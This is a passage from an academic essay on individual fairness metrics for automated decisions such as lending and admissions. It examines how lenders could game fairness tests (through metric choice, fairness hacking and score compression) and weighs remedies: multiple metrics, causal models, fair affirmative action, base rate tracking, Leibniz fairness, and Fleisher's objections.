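In the lending example, a credit bureau could act as the data owner. It would calculate scores that satisfy the regulator's metric, use each score as the applicant's chance in a lottery, and send the lender only the results. If the metric counted only merit, the bureau could not make the deduction. The lender could not make it afterwards either, unless it knew the applicants' addresses, which most lenders do.

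The regulator must also control how the bureau or the lender calculates merit. Suppose the lender reports s − 0.3p as each applicant's merit and calls the second term an adjustment for residential stability. The regulator's formula then compares the reported figures, and the original scores pass.

Dwork and colleagues mention several existing metrics that do not come from regulators. These are credit scores, colleges' admissions formulas and AALIM, a project that helps cardiologists find earlier patients similar to the one they are treating. Fleisher doubts that AALIM could supply a fairness metric, because a measure built for diagnosis is unlikely to contain the necessary moral judgements. For example, two patients with similar hearts can differ in ways that affect what an insurer must do to treat them fairly.

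Insurance law in many US states comes closer to an official metric, since it requires differences in premiums to reflect differences in expected costs. Insurers must therefore compare people by expected cost, but they estimate those costs with their own models. The Illinois amendment on zip codes restricts the use of that one feature in employment decisions. Neither rule prescribes distances between people.

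### Shopping for a favourable test

A developer who can choose the test has a reason to look for one their system passes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. They suggest that commercial and social pressure to present a model as unbiased may drive developers to search for a favorable test in the same way.

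A developer can change the result of a fairness analysis by keeping one fairness measure and changing which groups the analysis compares, or by keeping the groups and changing the measure. A test of both methods used a US survey of medical spending and a model that predicts how much care patients will use. On race, 4 of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and the other 8 against black people, so a developer could find support for a claim of bias against either group.

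The survey had 134 yes-or-no attributes, and anyone who tests that many will find some gaps by chance. The usual remedy is to widen each confidence interval to account for the number of tests. For race, one measure showed a gap of 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After correction for 134 tests, the interval included 0. But a company could use this correction to hide a real gap, because each irrelevant attribute it adds to the analysis widens the interval.

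Meding and Hagendorff therefore recommend that developers decide which attributes to test before they see the data, justify their choice of measure, and eventually register both in advance. They mainly study group measures, but a lender could also try twenty similarity metrics and report only the one that made its system look fair. Registration would prevent this, but a lender that planned the deduction from the start could still register a weight of 0.3 on postcode and then build a system to match.

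### Requiring a pass under several metrics

A regulator might accept metrics from several parties and require the system to pass under all of them. As with separate panels of respondents, the system then has to comply with the smallest distance that any of the metrics d₁ to dₖ gives each pair:

D(Mx, My) ≤ min{d₁(x, y), …, dₖ(x, y)}.

In the postcode example, the critic's metric never gives a larger distance than the lender's, so the lender's has no effect once the regulator adds the critic's. The largest permitted gap between the groups' average scores then falls from 0.24 to 0. The lender cannot undo this by proposing more permissive metrics, because they do not change the minimum distance.

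The combined test can be stricter than the smallest distances suggest. Suppose one panel thinks only repayment history matters and another thinks only income matters. Ana scores 0.9 on both, Ben scores 0.9 on history and 0.2 on income, and Carla scores 0.2 on both.

| Pair | Distance by history | Distance by income | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Ben and Carla | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
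| Ana and Carla | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ana and Ben must get the same score, as must Ben and Carla. Ana and Carla must therefore get the same score, even though Ana is better on both counts and both panels place them 0.7 apart. A large population will have many people like Ben who link applicants with little in common.

Each additional metric either lowers the limits or leaves them unchanged, so adding metrics pushes the system towards giving everyone the same score. A system that gives everyone the same score always passes, however many metrics there are. Anyone allowed to add a metric can block any difference in treatment by proposing the trivial metric, so the regulator would have to judge which metrics to admit.

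Dwork and colleagues mention a related idea, which they had not worked out, of letting each user pick a metric from a menu. They ask whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. One way to do so is to require each pair of people to satisfy both members' chosen metrics. Suppose Ana lives in postcode 1, has merit 0.7 and chooses the metric that counts only merit, while everyone else keeps the lender's. Every applicant with merit 0.7, in either postcode, is then at distance 0 from Ana and must get the same score as her. Her choice therefore removes the deduction for all her neighbours with merit 0.7.

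This partly answers Eva's worry that an optimistic member of a minority might choose a metric that cannot detect racial bias, because other people's stricter choices would still protect that person. But when the lender compares two people who both chose a lenient metric, neither has this protection.

### Deriving the metric from a causal model

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, take into account why people's records differ by building distances from a structural causal model. The model has an equation that calculates each feature from the features that cause it and a background factor that stands for everything else. To find what a man's record would have been if he were a woman, one changes his gender, keeps his background factors, and recalculates the other features. Ehyaei and colleagues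 call the result his twin.

They define a causally fair dissimilarity function by two properties:

- The distance between a person and any of their twins is 0.
- A small change to the non-sensitive features, carried through the model, produces only a small distance. For every δ > 0 there is an ε such that changes of size ε or less keep the distance below δ.

In their example, gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the model is

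education = gender + U₁

income = gender + 2 × education + U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the background factors. A man with education 1 and income 1 must have U₁ = 0 and U₂ = −2. His twin therefore has education 0 and income −2. Adding up the differences in education and income would place the two 4 apart, but a causally fair function has to place them at 0.

Ehyaei and colleagues prove that if such a function also satisfies the triangle inequality, it depends only on the non-sensitive background factors. The proof covers models that, like this one, add each background factor to the effect of the causes. The result holds because replacing any two people with their twins who share one gender does not change the distance between them, so gender and its effects cannot influence that distance.

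Suppose that in the model for the postcode example, group membership influences where people live but not their merit. Ana belongs to group a and lives in postcode 1, but as a member of group b she would have lived in postcode 0. Her counterfactual twin has the same merit and a different postcode. The lender's metric places the two 0.3 apart, so the metric is not causally fair.

A causally fair metric would also close the gap between the groups' averages if nothing in the model influences group membership. In that case, both groups have the same distribution of background factors, because those factors are independent of one another. The metric depends only on the non-sensitive factors, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0. By the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, every system that passes then gives both groups the same average.

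This protection depends on the causal model. Suppose the lender instead claims that region of birth influences both group membership and postcode, and that group membership has no effect on where people live. Changing only Ana's group then leaves her postcode the same, so her twin is a neighbour with equal merit, and the lender's original metric places them at distance 0. That metric now qualifies as causally fair, and the gap of 0.24 returns. Both models can produce the same correlation between group and postcode, so one cannot tell from the correlation which model is right.

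People who agree on the first model may still not know who the twins are. If membership of group a only moves people into postcode 1, then 800 of the group's 900 residents there would have lived in postcode 0 had they been members of group b, but the records do not show which 800. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that their additive models may not capture real causal relationships. Such models are also a poor fit for a yes-or-no feature such as postcode.

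When the equations are unknown, developers can estimate them. Ehyaei and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that shrinks as the data grow, provided the estimated distances approach the true ones. They also fitted linear causal models to the Adult and COMPAS datasets and measured how many people had a similar counterpart who would get a different prediction. Their method left fewer people in this position than three alternatives did, and was slightly less accurate than ordinary training. But the fitted model also determined who counted as similar, so this result does not show that the model was correct.

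Fleisher discusses a method that requires a system to give the same result when only a person's sensitive features change, and objects that it would rule out affirmative action. A causal metric avoids this problem because its causal model also recalculates the person's other features. If, according to the model, disadvantages linked to race lowered a black applicant's SAT score from 1400 to 1250, her counterfactual twin has a score of 1400, and the college must treat the two alike. Someone still has to defend both the 150-point figure and the view that the college should compensate for it.

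### Relaxing the condition between groups

Group criteria can limit the damage from uncorrected flaws in a metric. The simplest approach adds statistical parity to the Lipschitz condition, but Dwork and colleagues show that this can leave the vendor with almost no choice. Suppose a low-credit segment contains every member of a minority and an equal number of people from the majority, and the metric places this segment far from everyone else. The Lipschitz condition requires the vendor to treat everyone in the segment alike, and parity requires it to treat the minority like the majority on average. Together, these rules make it give nearly everyone the same mix of offers.

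Their alternative, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between the groups. With a as the disadvantaged group, it works as follows:

1. Each member of group a gets a probability distribution over the members of group b. Similar members of a must get similar distributions, and together the distributions must cover group b evenly. An optimisation procedure finds the assignment with the lowest average distance.
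2. The vendor's loss function and the Lipschitz condition determine the treatment of group b alone. The loss for each person in b also includes the losses for the members of a assigned to them. Each member of a then receives the average treatment of the people in their distribution.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the result satisfies parity up to a chosen tolerance and the Lipschitz condition within each group. Pairs from different groups can violate this condition, meaning that the difference in their treatment exceeds the distance between them. The largest such excess for each member of group a, averaged over the group, is at most the average distance in step 1. Dwork and colleagues also allow a version in which the vendor has no say over group a, for instance because it knows little about the group or has discriminated against it before.

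In the postcode example, this method removes the gap between the groups' averages but may leave the deduction in place. If the lender scores group b by s − 0.3p, both groups average 0.62, but people in postcode 1 can still lose out to equally deserving people in postcode 0.

The method can also compress the scores in group a. Two of its members who share a postcode and have merits of 0.3 and 1 are 0.7 apart, so their distributions over group b must overlap by at least 30%. If the lender scores group b by merit, from 0.3 to 1, the scores of these two members can differ by at most 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while the scores of two neighbours in group b with the same merits differ by 0.7. The strongest members of group a may therefore score lower than equally strong members of group b, even though the groups' average scores match.

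Parity for a group also does not protect smaller groups within it. Dwork and colleagues give the example of an advertiser that reaches HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else but excludes those who have AIDS. They leave open how to extend fair affirmative action to overlapping protected groups.

### Base rate tracking

In its full form, Eva's criterion requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their expected base rates, where a group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The score gap must therefore be no larger than the base-rate gap, which corresponds to the Lipschitz condition, and no smaller, which corresponds to the inverse condition.

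Eva leaves open whether to compare the groups by differences or ratios, so someone still has to choose, and the choice can change the result. If 10% of one group and 20% of the other default, the second group's rate is 10 percentage points higher by difference and twice as high by ratio.

| Average risk scores | Difference (must be 0.10) | Ratio (must be 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.40 | 0.10, passes | 1.33, fails |
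| 0.15 and 0.30 | 0.15, fails | 2, passes |

This is a much smaller choice than setting a metric for every pair of people, but a developer could still pick whichever version its system passes.

Adding base rate tracking to a bad metric can leave most of the harm in place. The criterion detects the lender's original deduction. But suppose the lender keeps its declared metric and scores everyone in postcode 0 by merit and everyone in postcode 1 by

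score = 0.52 + 0.2s.

The scores in postcode 1 now run only from 0.58 to 0.72. None differs from the applicant's merit by more than 0.28, so every pair from different postcodes passes under the declared metric. Pairs from the same postcode pass too, because the formula shrinks the differences between them. Both groups average 0.65, which satisfies base rate tracking and statistical parity for scores.

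If the lender then sets the cut-off at 0.75, it rejects everyone in postcode 1 and accepts about 36% of postcode 0. As a result, 36 of the 1,000 members of group a get loans, compared with 321 of the 1,000 members of group b. Checking the decisions for statistical parity would reveal this disparity, so a regulator should apply group criteria to the final decisions as well as to the scores.

Eva would combine base rate tracking with other group criteria, but he notes that base rate tracking is incompatible, except in trivial cases, with requiring both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. A single criterion can also miss a large disparity. When Meding and Hagendorff simulated an algorithm whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, three measures, including statistical parity, showed no bias. A regulator will therefore need more than one group criterion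 but cannot require all of them.

### Räz's recommendations and Leibniz fairness

Räz also recommends combining individual and group fairness, since each can prevent some gerrymandering of the other. He says a fairness condition may need to preserve other structure, such as order, as well as distances, and should take account of the size and structure of the feature space, the groups and the possible predictions. It may have to do without numerical distances between predictions when people cannot compare them on one scale. He adds that a notion of fairness may depend on true outcomes but does not have to.

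Examining the feature space would reveal a metric built on unique identifiers. It would be less effective against the lender, because a postcode with two values is an ordinary feature. Requiring applicants to be ranked by merit would prevent both the deduction and the compressed scores, since both place some applicants below others with less merit.

In the 2022 preprint of the same paper, Räz went further and proposed "Leibniz fairness", which the journal version omits. To construct a fair system, someone with unlimited resources would take a finite set of people and decide the exact probability of every outcome for each of them, weighing individual features, merit, group membership, moral principles and intuitions about the case. Räz names the idea after Leibniz because the result would be the fairest predictor of all possible worlds.

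Such a list prevents gerrymandering entirely, because any change to the system would depart from the list. It also rules out raising everyone's risk score by the same amount, a change that no metric can prevent. Räz compares the list to the one-time pad, an encryption method that is perfectly secure but usually impractical.

For the lender's 2,000 applicants, the list would have 2,000 entries, far fewer than the roughly 2 million distances between them. But it wouldn't cover the next applicant. Räz holds that adding one person means starting again, because the newcomer may change how the others ought to be treated. He offers Leibniz fairness as an ideal rather than a formal test. Practical measures should approximate it, so that people can ask whether each departure from it is justified.

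The proposal seems more useful as a way of thinking than as a safeguard. It prevents manipulation only after someone has written the list, and a lender that wrote its own list could build the deduction into every entry. Because the list directly prescribes how each person is treated, Westen's complaint that equality is superfluous applies more to this proposal than to individual fairness.

### The dispute over prior judgements

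Every restriction so far requires someone to decide what may count before the test is applied. Fleisher takes this dependence on prior moral judgements as evidence that individual fairness cannot define fairness, since a definition should explain what is fair to someone who does not yet know. Treating similar people similarly is at most a necessary condition for fairness, and necessary conditions can be uninformative. Fleisher gives the example that being born on Earth is, for now, necessary for getting into college.

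One reply is that the metric combines moral judgements people have already made and helps apply them consistently. Suppose a regulator decides that merit should count and postcode should not. The metric turns these judgements into limits on how differently the applicants in each of about 2 million pairs can be treated. Checking the Lipschitz condition then reveals pairs that break these limits, including many that nobody had thought to compare. Fleisher finds this reply promising, although it gives up the claim to define fairness.

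Another reply appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. If individual fairness fits well with our considered judgements, we have reason to accept it. Fleisher correctly answers that a justified belief need not be a definition, but this matters less to a regulator, who needs a workable test rather than a definition.

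Fleisher also objects that for some tasks no accurate metric can exist. In one example, two university applicants, Bridget and Claire, have the same grades and SAT scores of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee still cannot decide. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points should have made Claire the better candidate. Fleisher concludes that the values involved are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

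To show why this rules out a metric, Fleisher introduces Alice, an ideal applicant. The committee cannot choose between Bridget and Claire, so they must be equally far from Alice. The same holds for Bridget and the improved Claire. But the improved Claire is better than the original, so she must be closer to Alice. With A for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire and C⁺ for Claire with 1320 points,

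d(A, B) = d(A, C⁺) < d(A, C) = d(A, B),

which is impossible.

The argument seems to prove less than this. The two equalities rest on the assumption that two applicants are equally far from the ideal whenever the committee cannot choose between them, which a similarity metric does not require. The committee could place Bridget 0.20 from Alice, Claire 0.21 and the improved Claire 0.19, and still find the choice hard, because the distances limit differences in treatment but do not determine whom to admit.

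There may still be no fact that determines whether differences in volunteering and science prizes put two people 0.1 or 0.3 apart. The test can be used despite some of this uncertainty. If everyone agrees that the distance between Bridget and Claire lies in that range, a difference of 0.05 in their chances of admission passes the test, a difference of 0.5 fails, and only differences between 0.1 and 0.3 are disputed.

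Fleisher also considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of people by similarity, but notes that this would not show how large the differences are, so it would restrict treatment less. In Fleisher's view, group measures avoid the problem because they only require knowing which group each person belongs to. They still require moral choices, as the 12 conflicting measures in the medical survey show.

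Defenders can also reply that making the prior judgements explicit is, as Räz puts their case, "the whole point" of fairness through awareness. This defence has some force in the postcode example, because the critic can read the weight of 0.3 in the lender's formula and demand a reason for it. Without a published metric, she would have to work out the deduction from the scores.

The defence is weaker for metrics that people cannot understand. A Mahalanobis distance on 100 features can have 5,050 separate entries, and most applicants could not work out from them which judgements the metric encodes. A regulator that wanted a real debate about such a metric would also have to publish the distances between some typical applicants.
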